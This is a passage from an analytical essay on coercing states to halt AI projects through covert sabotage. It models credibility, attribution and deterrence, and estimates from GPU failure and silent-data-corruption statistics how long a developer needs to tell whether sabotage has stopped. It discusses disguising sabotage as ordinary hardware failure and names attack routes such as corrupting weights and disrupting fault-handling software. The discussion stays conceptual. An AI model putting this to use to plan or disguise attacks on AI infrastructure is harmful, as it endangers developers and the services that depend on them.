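- **If exposure would cost him 10,** he expects to lose at most 6 from it. He acts even if Congress investigates.
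- **If exposure would cost him 100,** the whistleblower alone creates an expected loss of 20. He does not act, and Congress has no need to investigate.
- **If exposure would cost him 30,** he expects to lose 6 without an investigation and 18 with one. He would act if he knew that Congress would not investigate, and hold back if he knew that it would.

In the last case, Congress wants to investigate only if the president has probably acted, so neither side can make the same choice every time. The president sometimes acts, and Congress sometimes investigates. With these numbers, Congress investigates a third of the time, and the president loses 1 on average. He would lose nothing if he could convince Congress that he would never act.

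He can convince it by making exposure more damaging or more likely. If he raises the revelation cost above 50 by making the operation illegal, the risk of a whistleblower is enough on its own to deter him. The same is true if the revelation cost stays at 30 but he protects whistleblowers well enough that they would expose more than a third of such operations. In either case, Congress can stop investigating.

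A penalty's power to deter the president depends on its size multiplied by the chance of exposure, so even the largest penalty deters nothing if there is no chance of exposure. A law against sabotaging foreign AI projects would reassure nobody if no insider could report a violation.

Poznansky and Spaniel, in *The Logic of Credible Commitments in the Covert Sphere*, use the model to explain President Ford's intelligence reforms. From 1947 until the mid-1970s, Congress, the press and the public largely left covert action to the president, and presidents showed no interest in limiting it. The Watergate scandal and allegations of assassination plots and domestic spying ended that deference. In 1976 Ford issued Executive Order 11905, which banned political assassination and created an Intelligence Oversight Board to make whistleblowing easier. The timing fits the model, but this is a single case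 chosen to illustrate the theory, so it is only a weak test.

A state that never admits sabotage could still adopt such a rule. Ford banned a class of future acts, and a government could likewise ban sabotage of AI projects that have shut down. It would not have to say whether it had ever sabotaged one. This leaves open whether a foreign target could rely on the ban.

But Ford's reforms were meant to reassure Americans, and they would reassure a foreign government less. An insider who reports sabotage to an oversight board is telling other officials with access to secrets, so the target may never hear of it. How much exposure would hurt a leader also depends on whether people at home disapprove. Americans who objected to assassination plots might not object to sabotage that kept a rival from building superintelligence. Leaders can also loosen such rules when the public mood changes. As a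 possible example, Poznansky and Spaniel cite President George W. Bush's efforts to weaken the oversight board after the September 2001 attacks.

A state with no independent press or legislature, and no safe way for officials to report wrongdoing, could hardly make this kind of commitment. In a dispute between the United States and China, domestic oversight might therefore make the American promise slightly more credible, while the Chinese promise would need some other source of credibility.

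### Punishing a broken promise without knowing who broke it

The target might enforce the promise itself by punishing any breach, if it could tell who was responsible. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, the coerced target is a possible attacker deciding whether to hold back. After it complies, the target becomes the defender, and the state that promised to stop becomes one of several possible attackers.

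The usual worry is that denial lowers the expected penalty for breaking a promise to stop. If the target would impose a penalty of 100 for a breach but has only a 30% chance of identifying the culprit, the saboteur expects to lose 30. Baliga and colleagues show that the presence of other suspects weakens deterrence further.

In their model, a defender gains something from retaliating, perhaps by disrupting the attack or discouraging others, but loses 1 if it hits an innocent party, so it retaliates only if the gain is larger than the probability that the suspect is innocent. Suppose the gain is 0.7. State A has promised to stop sabotaging the target, and state B has promised nothing. The target thinks there is a 10% chance that A will sabotage it this year, a 10% chance that B will, and an 80% chance that neither will. Sabotage by either state would cause a suspicious breakdown 90% of the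 time, and such a breakdown happens by accident 5% of the time.

If a breakdown occurs, the target should put the chance that A caused it at about 41%. That leaves a 59% chance that A is innocent, which is below 70%, so the target retaliates against A. If B becomes more aggressive, so that its chance of sabotage is 30%, the chance that A caused the same breakdown is only 23%. The target then leaves A alone, even though A is just as likely to break its promise as before.

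A knows that B will get more of the blame, so A has less reason to keep its promise to stop. Baliga and colleagues describe this as hiding behind a more aggressive attacker. This is a problem for MAIM even if, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a developer fears sabotage no matter who carries it out. The more states that might sabotage a project, the harder it is for the developer to hold any one of them to a promise to stop.

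An AI developer's most natural way to punish a broken promise is to restart the project. To do that, the developer must decide whether anyone broke the promise, but it doesn't need to prove who did. If B caused the damage, restarting also ends the bargain with A, which kept its word.

Better detection may not strengthen deterrence. Suppose new monitoring reveals tampering by B that used to go unnoticed, but the clues look just like those A would leave. Those clues are now weaker evidence against A, and the target may stop acting on them. Baliga and colleagues find that better detection strengthens deterrence when the target can clearly identify who carried out the newly discovered attacks, and that reducing false alarms always strengthens it.

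The defender also deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to retaliating, so the complying state could announce what evidence would make it restart its project. It should not promise to react to every suspicious event, because if the announcement makes sabotage rarer, a larger share of ambiguous breakdowns will be accidents.

The strongest objection to this pessimism is that coercers reveal themselves by what they want. *Deterring Cyber Coercion* argues that analysts exaggerate the problem of anonymity because they confuse the attacker's identity with its interests, which a coercer has to make known. This is persuasive while a demand is outstanding. If an AI project is damaged a week after refusing a rival's demand to close, there are few likely suspects. After the project closes, further damage no longer serves that demand, so motive is weaker evidence of who is responsible at the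 point when the target needs to know whether the promise still holds.

Governments may not reason as coolly as the defender in the model. The experiment on anger suggests that a victim may feel sure of the culprit on thin evidence. This could make a coercer more careful about breaking its promise, but it could also ruin a bargain the coercer had kept. Anger doesn't always lead to retaliation, though. Washington suspected al-Qaeda of the boat bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000, but Pischedda and colleagues report that Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided not to retaliate because the evidence was inconclusive.

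### Why denial can make stopping easier

Denial makes it harder for the target to see and enforce restraint, but it may also make restraint more likely, because a government that has never admitted an operation has fewer obstacles to ending it.

A leader can end a covert campaign with an order. He needs no vote in the legislature, and opponents cannot accuse him of weakness for dropping a policy they have never heard of. Sanctions are harder to lift because legislators and allies who want them to continue can obstruct relief. Many of them would not know about a covert campaign, so they could not obstruct a deal to end it.

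A saboteur can design the weapon to stop on its own. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) reports that Stuxnet's creators included code that would make the worm stop and delete itself in 2012. They did this to avoid discovery, and the date did not depend on Iran's actions, but the example shows that sabotage can end without any public act.

Denial also makes it easier for the target to give in. Schelling observed that a state that changes course under a threat visibly submits, which can damage its reputation and invite demands from others. If nobody has publicly made a threat, the target can present its retreat as its own decision. Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, calls this an "off-ramp of inconspicuous compliance" and gives Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic as an example of pressure that allows it. An AI developer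 could say it cancelled a training run because the results were poor or the electricity was too expensive.

A coercer can get these benefits without lying outright. *#SorryNotSorry* (2021) finds that "non-denial denials" and refusals to comment make cyber operations considerably more useful than scholars had thought. A government that has only declined to discuss its intelligence activities can later promise restraint without contradicting itself.

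Secrecy may also keep a crisis calm enough for bargaining. During the Korean War, the United States concealed its knowledge that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting, which helped both governments keep the war limited. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Denying the Obvious* found that denials reduce the pressure to escalate, but Pischedda and Cheon found no significant difference in support for American military retaliation between people who read that Russia claimed responsibility for the explosion and people who read that it denied responsibility.

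This argument is weakened by the fact that the features that make sabotage easy to stop also make it easy to resume. A leader who can stop without a vote can also resume without one, and will suffer no more political damage from resuming than from stopping. Troitskiy warns more broadly that relying on ambiguity and quiet exits may make low-level attacks seem normal and encourage more of them.

### Sabotage that the target never notices

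Sabotage seems to avoid the assurance problem altogether if the target never learns of it, because the target then cannot ask for a promise that it will stop. Damage that the target blames on faulty parts cannot coerce it by itself, but Vićić and colleagues argue that such damage can make an open threat more effective by persuading the target that its project is likely to fail.

In their model, a state wants to complete a project, such as a nuclear weapons programme, but is unsure whether it can. A rival threatens sanctions unless the state gives up. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the state and sanctions would reduce its payoff by 30. If its chance of success is *b*, continuing is worth 100*b* − 30 and giving up is worth 0, so it gives up if it thinks *b* is below 30%.

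The target does not know *b* directly. It has to judge from the project's performance, which the rival can secretly make look worse. Suppose that sabotage halves the apparent chance of success, so that a project with a true chance of 50% looks like one with 25%. The sabotage does no physical damage in the model and only misleads the target. If *V* is the value of the project, *S* the cost of sanctions, *k* the factor by which sabotage shrinks the apparent chance, and *w* the target's belief that its rival lacks the ability to sabotage it, the target gives up when the apparent chance is no higher than

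**S / (V × [w + (1 − w)k])**

With *w* at 0.8 and *k* at 2, this comes to 25%. A target under attack sees only half its true chance, so it gives up whenever the true chance is 50% or less. Without sabotage, it would have continued with any chance above 30%.

The calculation slightly exaggerates the effect because it keeps the target's suspicion at 20% however badly the project performs, when poor results should raise it. If every true chance of success is equally likely beforehand, correcting for this lowers the 50% limit to 45%, so the effect remains.

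Sabotage no longer affects when the target gives up if the target expects it. If *w* falls to zero, the target doubles the apparent chance and gives up below a true chance of 30%, as it would have without sabotage. The rival still has to continue, because if it stopped while the target kept doubling every figure, the target would overestimate its prospects and give up only below a true chance of 15%. Vićić and colleagues conclude that the rival might be better off publicly abandoning the capability, but that the target would have little reason to believe it, because the rival would do better still by only pretending to.

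This result is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which requires rivals to expect sabotage but also depends on some attacks being mistaken for bad luck in training. A developer that expects sabotage will discount a disappointing training run and may conclude that its model is better than the results suggest.

The model does not remove the need for a promise. Its payoff of zero for giving up assumes that the rival will then certainly withhold sanctions. If the target instead expects a 50% chance of sanctions after giving up, its expected payoff from doing so falls to −15. It then continues if the project's true chance of success is above 15% without sabotage, or above 25% with hidden sabotage of the kind described earlier. If it is certain that sanctions will follow either way, it gives up only if it believes the project is hopeless. Hidden sabotage increases the effect of a believable promise about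 sanctions, but cannot replace one.

A promise is unnecessary only when stopping saves the target a cost that is not a punishment. Vićić and colleagues note that their mechanism works with any cost the target can avoid by abandoning the project. Training a large AI model is expensive, and a company that sees poor results may cancel the run to save money. That decision makes sense without a promise from any foreign government. But the company has not agreed to any limit, and it may try again with a new design.

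The historical evidence for the model is thin. At Natanz the centrifuge failure rate may have been over 20%, compared with a normal rate of up to 10%, and Iran responded by dismissing scientists. Vićić and colleagues think this loss of confidence helped bring Iran to negotiations, though they accept that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Much harsher sanctions began in 2010, the year researchers discovered Stuxnet, and most of the bargaining took place after Iran knew about the worm.

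They also discuss North Korea, where Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage after a series of missile failures. He honoured his missile scientists instead of dismissing them, and the programme continued. The model predicts this response from a target that expects sabotage. However, officials and experts disagree about whether the United States ever seriously tried to sabotage the programme.

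### When denial helps more than it hurts

For sabotage that the target has noticed, the two sides of the argument can go into the earlier inequality. Let F be the cost to the target of being seen to give in. Under open pressure it complies when V + F < (p − q)C. If denial removes F completely and the punishment stays equally severe, it helps the coercer as long as

**F > (fall in p + rise in q) × C**

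If avoiding humiliation is worth 20 to the target and avoiding the punishment is worth 100, denial helps if the fall in p and the rise in q add up to less than 0.2. A small loss of trust is worth accepting if denial spares the target a lot of humiliation, but when the punishment is severe, even a small loss of trust can outweigh that benefit.

Denial may also lower q if the target's main fear is that the coercer's legislature or allies will prevent the coercer from stopping, because a secret order to stop avoids those obstacles. It doesn't help when the target mainly fears that the coercer will cheat, since secrecy hides the evidence the target wants.

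Unacknowledged sabotage is therefore most promising in a short dispute between two states that know each other's demands, where the target cares a lot about its reputation and few others have reason to attack it. Open pressure suits a ban on an AI project better, because the ban would have to last for years and several governments might want to sabotage the same developer. Denial could still help at the beginning, when the developer is deciding whether it can accept being seen to stop.

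## How could the target tell that the sabotage has stopped?

A developer that gives up a forbidden project will look for signs that the saboteur has stopped too. Covert sabotage of an AI project is likely to look like faulty equipment or a disappointing training run, and large AI clusters have both even without sabotage, so its end is much harder to detect than an end to missile strikes. The developer has to judge from the number, timing and causes of ordinary-looking failures, which can take months or years.

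### Damage that looks like bad luck

According to *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran's Nuclear Program*, the United States and Israel first used Stuxnet in Iran in 2007, to silently speed up centrifuges until they destroyed themselves. Centrifuges also break for ordinary reasons, so the engineers at Natanz saw only more of the breakdowns they already had.

Stuxnet's damage was disguised as ordinary equipment failure, so Iran could not tell from its machines when the attack began and would have had the same difficulty telling when it ended. If the United States had called off the worm after a secret bargain, breakages would have fallen back towards their normal rate, but they would also have fallen if Iran had bought better parts or hired better engineers.

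Another piece of malware shows how long the uncertainty can last. SentinelOne's *fast16* describes sabotage software that dates back to 2005 and tampered with the results of high-precision calculations (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, it fed engineers, probably in Iran, false data about simulated nuclear detonations so that they would think their tests were failing. Researchers had found the malware years before anyone worked out what it did. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) puts its use years before Stuxnet, while Zero Day treats the two as contemporaries. If specialists with a copy of the code still disagree about when the attack took place, the engineers it targeted could hardly have known in which month it stopped.

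Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training offers similar cover, partly because it is non-deterministic, so the same run started twice from the same point can turn out differently. They also count cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often as covert sabotage. GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI training, often fail even without sabotage.

Training can also go wrong without stopping the machines. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists sudden jumps in the model's error, runs that stop converging, and subtle losses of quality. Many of these problems come from the model's design, data or training settings, and some come from faulty hardware.

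A quiet spell can mislead engineers into thinking a problem is over, as *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a case at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Engineers started ten training runs on the same cluster from the same saved copy of a model. The model's error jumped in the first two runs, but the third and fourth went smoothly. The error jumped again in the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, at different points from before. The cause was a defective GPU, not an attacker.

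### How often AI clusters fail on their own

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 7.8 a day. The GPUs work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Newer clusters are larger and fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine a day. The paper's expected rate on 100,000 GPUs is one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. On a cluster of only 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days, counting only faults that the hardware reported through error codes.

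Many failures come without a useful error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 38,000 explicit failures and about 6,000 implicit ones in three months, across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. In an implicit failure, a job hung, slowed down or produced meaningless numbers for no obvious reason.

The natural fault that most resembles covert sabotage is silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without setting off an alarm. Meta attributed only six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to it. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, and engineers needed between several hours and several days to trace each one. They eventually attributed the problems to seven servers. In one case the only sign was a sudden jump in 32 of the model's two trillion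 parameters. Zheng and colleagues report that Google sees such an event in its clusters every one to two weeks.

Those figures cover only the corruption that somebody noticed. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built software to look for corruption during training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or roughly one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible training failure.

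Operators often don't find out why a machine failed, because they don't need to. During the Llama 3 run, automated systems handled nearly every problem, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. ByteDance's system removes whole groups of suspect machines without waiting for an exact diagnosis, because thousands of GPUs would sit idle in the meantime. This makes commercial sense, but it doesn't establish why the machines failed, which a victim of sabotage would most want to know.

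### Counting failures

The most obvious test is to count failures after the agreement and see whether there are too many. Suppose a saboteur who hasn't stopped makes a cluster like Meta's fail 10% more often, or about 8.6 times a day instead of 7.8. The daily count varies a good deal by chance, so the target has to wait for the difference to stand out. It wants the chance of accusing a saboteur who has stopped and the chance of missing one who hasn't to be no more than 5% each.

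If failures occur independently of one another, at a normal rate of λ a day that the target knows, the number of days it needs to detect a rise of r is about

**T = 1.645² × (1 + √(1 + r))² / (λr²)**

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which 5% of a normal distribution lies. If the target has 7.8 failures a day without sabotage (λ) and sabotage adds 10% (r = 0.1), the wait is about 146 days. By then the target should have seen about 1,139 failures if the sabotage has stopped and 1,253 if it hasn't, so it can treat a count below about 1,194 as a sign that the sabotage has stopped.

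The wait depends heavily on how large a rise the saboteur causes. A 20% rise would show in about 38 days, but a 5% rise would take about 569 days. The wait also depends on the size of the cluster, as the table shows for the clusters described above.

| Cluster | Normal failures a day | Days to detect a 10% rise | Days to detect one extra failure a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs | 0.3 | about 3,700 | 8 |
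| 16,384 GPUs (Llama 3) | 7.8 | 146 | 90 |
| About 32,000 GPUs | 9.2 | 123 | 105 |
| About 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 14 | 871 |

A larger cluster produces more failures, so a given percentage rise can be detected sooner. But if a saboteur causes a fixed number of failures, they are much harder to detect on a larger cluster. One extra failure a day would be easy to notice on 504 GPUs but would take well over two years to detect on 100,000.

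These figures are optimistic, because real failure rates do not stay constant. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) followed two Meta clusters for 11 months. In one, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days as engineers fixed a faulty driver and a few servers developed bad network links. A 10% change would be undetectable amid sevenfold variation. The apparent rate also tended to rise when Meta added a health check, because the check revealed faults that had probably existed already. A target that improves its monitoring just after an agreement may therefore see more failures and conclude that the saboteur has increased its attacks.

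The target could just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a deal for a drop in incidents that had another cause. Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found, 13 came in the first half of the period and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs. If ByteDance had made a deal with a suspected saboteur at the midpoint, the drop would have made it look as if the saboteur had stopped. Chance would produce a drop this large only about 5% of the time if the underlying rate were constant, so a standard statistical test would have supported the wrong conclusion.

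The target may also not know its normal rate, because it may never have run its cluster without sabotage. If it has to compare the periods before and after the agreement, it needs roughly 300 days of records from each to detect the same 10% difference.

Even a clear result would show only that something had changed, not why. If failures doubled from the Llama 3 rate, the target could detect the change within about two days. But breakages at Natanz may also have doubled, and the engineers there still could not explain them.

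### Waiting through a quiet period

For rarer and more serious incidents, such as a ruined training run, the target can look at how long it has gone without one. Suppose a saboteur who continues would strike at random, on average once every 90 days, and that the target would notice every strike and nothing else looks like one. Suppose also that, before the quiet period begins, the target thinks the sabotage is as likely to continue as to stop.

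The chance that an active saboteur would leave the target alone for *t* days is e^(−t/90). Because the target started at even odds, the odds that the sabotage continues after *t* quiet days are also e^(−t/90). The probability that it continues falls below 40% after about 36 days and below 10% after about 198. The 40% threshold matters because the target in the earlier example complies only if it puts the chance of further punishment below 0.4.

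Different starting points give very different waits:

| Assumption | Days until doubt falls below 40% | Days until doubt falls below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A strike every 90 days, even odds | 36 | 198 |
| A strike every 30 days, even odds | 12 | 66 |
| A strike every year, even odds | 148 | 802 |
| A strike every 90 days, 80% initial doubt | 161 | 322 |

The target has to guess how often the saboteur would strike, and its record of past attacks is a poor guide if it missed most of them. It may also miss new ones. If the saboteur struck every 90 days on average and the target noticed only one strike in six, the share of silent corruption at ByteDance that caused visible failures, the target would see a strike every 540 days on average. After seeing no strikes for about 219 days, it could put the probability that the sabotage was continuing below 40%. Getting below 10% would take more than three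 years.

Time helps much less if the saboteur might pause and resume later. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the sabotage has ended for good, a 25% chance that it continues as before, and a 25% chance that a patient saboteur is waiting to resume. A quiet period makes an active saboteur less likely, but it doesn't help the target distinguish a patient saboteur from one that has stopped for good. The target's total doubt that the sabotage has ended starts at 50%, takes about 99 days of quiet to fall below 40%, and never falls below a third. If the target began by putting the chance of a patient saboteur at 35% and of an active one at 15%, its doubt would never fall below 41%, and no quiet period would be long enough to satisfy the target in the earlier example.

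A saboteur who knows how long the target intends to watch can wait that long before resuming. If a developer says it will return to normal security after 198 days without apparent sabotage, a patient saboteur knows when to start again. An open-ended watch avoids this problem, but someone has to keep funding it. Waiting has a drawback for the saboteur, because the target suffers no damage in the meantime, but a coercer whose demand has been met may not need to cause any.

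### When an accident looks like a broken promise

So far the target has seen no failures. Suppose instead that accidents indistinguishable from sabotage also occur, once every 90 days on average. The target will then see an average of one ambiguous failure every 90 days if the saboteur has stopped, and two if it hasn't. An ambiguous failure is therefore twice as likely if the sabotage continues, so each one doubles the odds that the saboteur is still active. It takes about 62 more days without a failure to bring those odds back down to where they were.

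If the target's doubt had just fallen to 40%, a single accident would raise it back to 57%, and in the earlier example the target would then restart its project. Even if the saboteur keeps its word, there is a one-in-three chance of at least one accident in the first 36 days and an 89% chance in the first 198. Allowing for such setbacks, the target would need about 119 days on average to reduce its doubt to 40% and about 644 to reduce it to 10%.

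When accidents are more frequent, each one is less alarming, but the target has to wait longer. If accidents were ten times as common as strikes, each would raise the odds that sabotage is continuing by only a tenth, and fewer than nine quiet days would undo that increase. But an accident would occur every nine days, so the average wait for doubt to fall to 10% would be more than 11 years. Quiet periods would then provide almost no evidence, and the target would have to go back to counting failures.

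The calculation assumes that the target knows how common accidents are and weighs each one correctly. In practice, its judgement will depend on what it expects. Zheng and colleagues found that ByteDance's engineers, who were not expecting sabotage, blamed their own software first and often spent days or weeks looking for bugs that did not exist. A developer that a foreign government has just forced to stop a project will be expecting sabotage, so it may respond to the same faults by looking first for an intruder.

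The target will seldom be able to tell from the symptoms whether the sabotage has stopped. Wan and colleagues traced 26 hangs in ByteDance's largest jobs over one month, 21 to hardware or other infrastructure and five to the users' own code. They warn that when a job fails just after a change of code, it is hard to tell whether the code or the machines caused the failure. A developer that has just complied with a saboteur's demands will probably move its machines to other work and install new software on them, so it may see a burst of failures unrelated to sabotage while it is watching for a broken promise. Iran has faced the same difficulty with unexplained explosions at its military and nuclear sites.

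If the target mistakes an accident for sabotage, the saboteur can do little to correct the mistake. A government that denied its real attacks will also deny causing an accident, so the target has little reason to believe the denial. An open coercer has a record of admitting what it did, so its denials carry some weight.

### The evidence arrives after the decision

In the earlier example, a target that thinks the sabotage is as likely to continue as to stop has a doubt of 50%, so it refuses to comply. Thirty-six quiet days would be enough to change its mind, but it will see them only if it complies first.

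The target can find out whether the coercer will keep its promise to stop only by complying and seeing whether the sabotage ends. Quiet periods before then can't show this. The coercer has every reason to attack while the project is running, so a long period without trouble suggests that the saboteur is weak or uninterested, which makes the threat less believable.

The developer could test whether compliance ends the sabotage by pausing for, say, 36 days and restarting if it is attacked. This is reasonable if a pause does little harm and the developer can pick up where it left off. It is less attractive in a close race, where rivals keep training their models during the pause. By the end of a 198-day test, the saboteur might have got most of what it wanted. A short test, however, gives the saboteur a reason to behave well only until the test is over.

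The experiment is also uninformative if the developer switches off its cluster, because there will be no training failures whether or not the saboteur has stopped. The calculations apply only if the machines keep running other work and a saboteur who meant to continue would attack that work too.

### What better forensics could change

Investigators can shorten the wait by detecting more of the strikes that would otherwise go unnoticed and by showing that particular failures were accidents. The standard tools do neither very well. Lei and colleagues ran the GPU maker's diagnostic tests on eight machines known to corrupt data, and the tests caught two. Zheng and colleagues report that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later. A developer will therefore often be mistaken if it treats clean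 results from the usual tests as proof of tampering.

Replaying the failed work is more reliable. ByteDance has two groups of machines repeat the calculations that preceded the failure, using the same data, and compares the results bit by bit. This requires removing the ordinary randomness from training, so that healthy machines always produce identical results. Zheng and colleagues measured no meaningful loss of speed from this change. Their system has dealt with 40 incidents of silent corruption and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. The system also removes some of the unpredictability that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to give saboteurs cover.

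The system that Lei and colleagues built looks for errors during training, and slowed training by only 0.86%. It caught all eight faulty machines they tested it on. Every incident it found in production recurred on the same GPU, as one would expect from a damaged chip. Chips also wear out, and in the sample that Zheng and colleagues studied, 40% of the faults first appeared about a year after installation. A developer that can trace an error to one ageing GPU, and reproduce it there, has good reason not to blame a foreign government.

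Investigating failures can greatly shorten the target's wait. Suppose accidents are as common as attacks, and investigators correctly identify nine accidents out of ten without ever mistaking an attack for an accident. If the target disregards the failures they identify as accidents, the average wait for its doubt to fall to 10% drops from 644 days to about 260. But if the investigators also mistake half of the attacks for accidents, the wait is about 616 days. A saboteur who learns which kinds of failure the target dismisses has a reason to imitate them.

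When replay works, it identifies the GPU that gave a wrong answer, but a chip that wore out may look the same as one that somebody damaged. Comparing machines reveals an error only if some of them get the answer right. The researchers who analysed fast16, quoted by The Hacker News, believe its makers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". If so, an engineer who compared two computers there would have got the same wrong answer from both. To guard against this, a developer needs some trusted machines and software that it keeps apart from the rest.

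The ByteDance systems are automated, but they follow fixed procedures and don't use AI to judge what caused a fault. AI models could take on the slower parts of an investigation, such as reading months of logs, checking every code change and working out what an unfamiliar program does. Researchers had Fast16 for years before anyone understood it, and AI could plausibly shorten such delays a great deal. Faster investigations would help the target expose continuing sabotage and clear a saboteur who had really stopped. But the same tools could help a saboteur design damage that looks more natural, so the net effect on how long the target must wait is uncertain.

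Faster analysis is least useful when the saboteur is lying low, because there is no new damage to analyse. Investigators might still find software that the saboteur left behind. An expiry date in the code would be some evidence that the attack was meant to end, but most leftover software would show only that the saboteur could resume. A government that had sincerely stopped might have left the same software in place because removing it risked discovery.

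## Does the sabotage end by itself once the forbidden AI project stops?

A government that only wants to prevent a dangerous training run has no reason to continue its sabotage, and nothing left to attack, once the target cancels the run. If that is right, the target has less need to look for signs of restraint, and the government could deny its sabotage forever without weakening its threat, because the sabotage would end even without a promise.

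In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly describes an ideally assuring threat as one that "loses its teeth upon the target's compliance". One of his examples is the McKinley Tariff of 1890, which put Hawaiian sugar at a disadvantage in the American market and caused a depression on the islands. Many planters who had opposed annexation by the United States came to favour it, because the penalty would disappear automatically once Hawaii was no longer a foreign market. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped to pay for their care. By paying to house the refugees in Turkey, the EU also made Turkey less likely to send them.

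Pauly borrows the political scientist Kenneth Oye's distinction between an extortionist, who says "do X or else I'll do Y", and an explainer, who says "If you do X, I'll have no need to do Y." Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as something close to explanation. They call the threat of sabotage self-defence and expect a state to disrupt projects it sees as imminent threats. On this view, a state that gave up its project would be safe because its rival would no longer have a motive for sabotage.

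But a penalty on foreign sugar could not apply to Hawaii once Hawaii was no longer foreign. An AI developer that cancels one project still has data centres, staff and customers, and the saboteur may still be able to reach all of them.

### How much harm can outlast the project

The inequality from the first section can take this into account. Let *s* be the share of the harm that could still fall on permitted work after the forbidden project has ended. Defiance is still worth V − pC, but compliance now risks only *s* times the original harm, so it is worth −qsC. The target complies when

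**V < (p − qs)C**

With V at 40, C at 100 and p at 0.8, the target complies as long as *q* times *s* is below 0.4. If *s* itself is below 0.4, no promise is needed, because the target does better by complying even if the saboteur is certain to carry on. If *s* is 0.6, *q* must be below about 0.67. If all the harm can continue (*s* = 1), *q* must be below 0.4, as before.

This partly supports the argument that the sabotage ends by itself. A target that would need a fairly trustworthy promise when *s* is 1 can manage with a poor one when *s* is 0.6.

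However, sabotage that harms only the forbidden project may be too weak to coerce anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from Iskander Rehman, of the American research organisation RAND, and colleagues, who point out that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose sabotage would destroy the project, worth 40, and do no other damage. C is then 40 and *s* is zero, so the right-hand side is 0.8 × 40, or 32. The target continues because it prefers an 80% chance of losing the project to the certainty of giving it up.

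The threat can work if a ruined training run also wastes money that the developer would have saved by stopping. In this example, the waste must exceed 10. Money already spent is lost either way, so the self-ending threat is stronger before a run begins than near its end.

Otherwise the coercer has to threaten something the target would keep after complying. If C is 100 and the lost project accounts for 40 of it, the other 60 has to fall on other work, which is the case above where *s* is 0.6. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about MAIM without discussing assurance. It argues that delaying a project would not deter a determined state, so the threat would probably have to extend to assets unrelated to AI. That would make the threat more frightening, but the target would still have those assets after closing the project, so it would again need a promise that they would not be attacked.

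Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. It could push the state towards less risky methods and make it divert money from research to protection. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down, but it doesn't help a coercer that wants the rival to choose to stop.

### What else runs on the same machines

The value of *s* depends partly on the method of sabotage. Corrupting the weights of one unfinished model does little further harm once its developer deletes that model. But Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest disrupting the software that handles faulty GPUs and undermining cooling or power. After the forbidden run ends, the same software may be used for permitted research, and the same cooling system may keep a public chatbot online. The engineers whose accounts the saboteur compromised will probably have moved to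 other projects in the same company.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a way to think about this overlap. It compares 24 technologies on two properties to explain why states limit some military technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. States have limited long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few uses. They have also limited nuclear technology, which is harder to recognise but has few uses, so inspectors can examine it closely and learn little about anything else. States have almost no agreements on technologies that are both hard to recognise and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

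A saboteur would need to distinguish forbidden AI from permitted AI, which is not quite the same as distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. A ban on very large training runs might be easier to check than a ban on military software. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes such projects fairly visible, though they warn that this could change. A ban on a particular ability would be much harder to check, because the forbidden model and a permitted one could run on identical machines and differ only in their code and weights.

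A country's hospitals, banks and armed forces may all depend on the data centres used for the forbidden training run. A saboteur with access to those data centres can therefore threaten much more than the project it objected to, even if outsiders can recognise the forbidden run.

The MAIM proposal compares its proposed inspections for protecting ordinary AI services to the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) mentions agreeing to make the infrastructure for AI development more specialised. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe make a related suggestion, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through distinct hardware,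 verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols.

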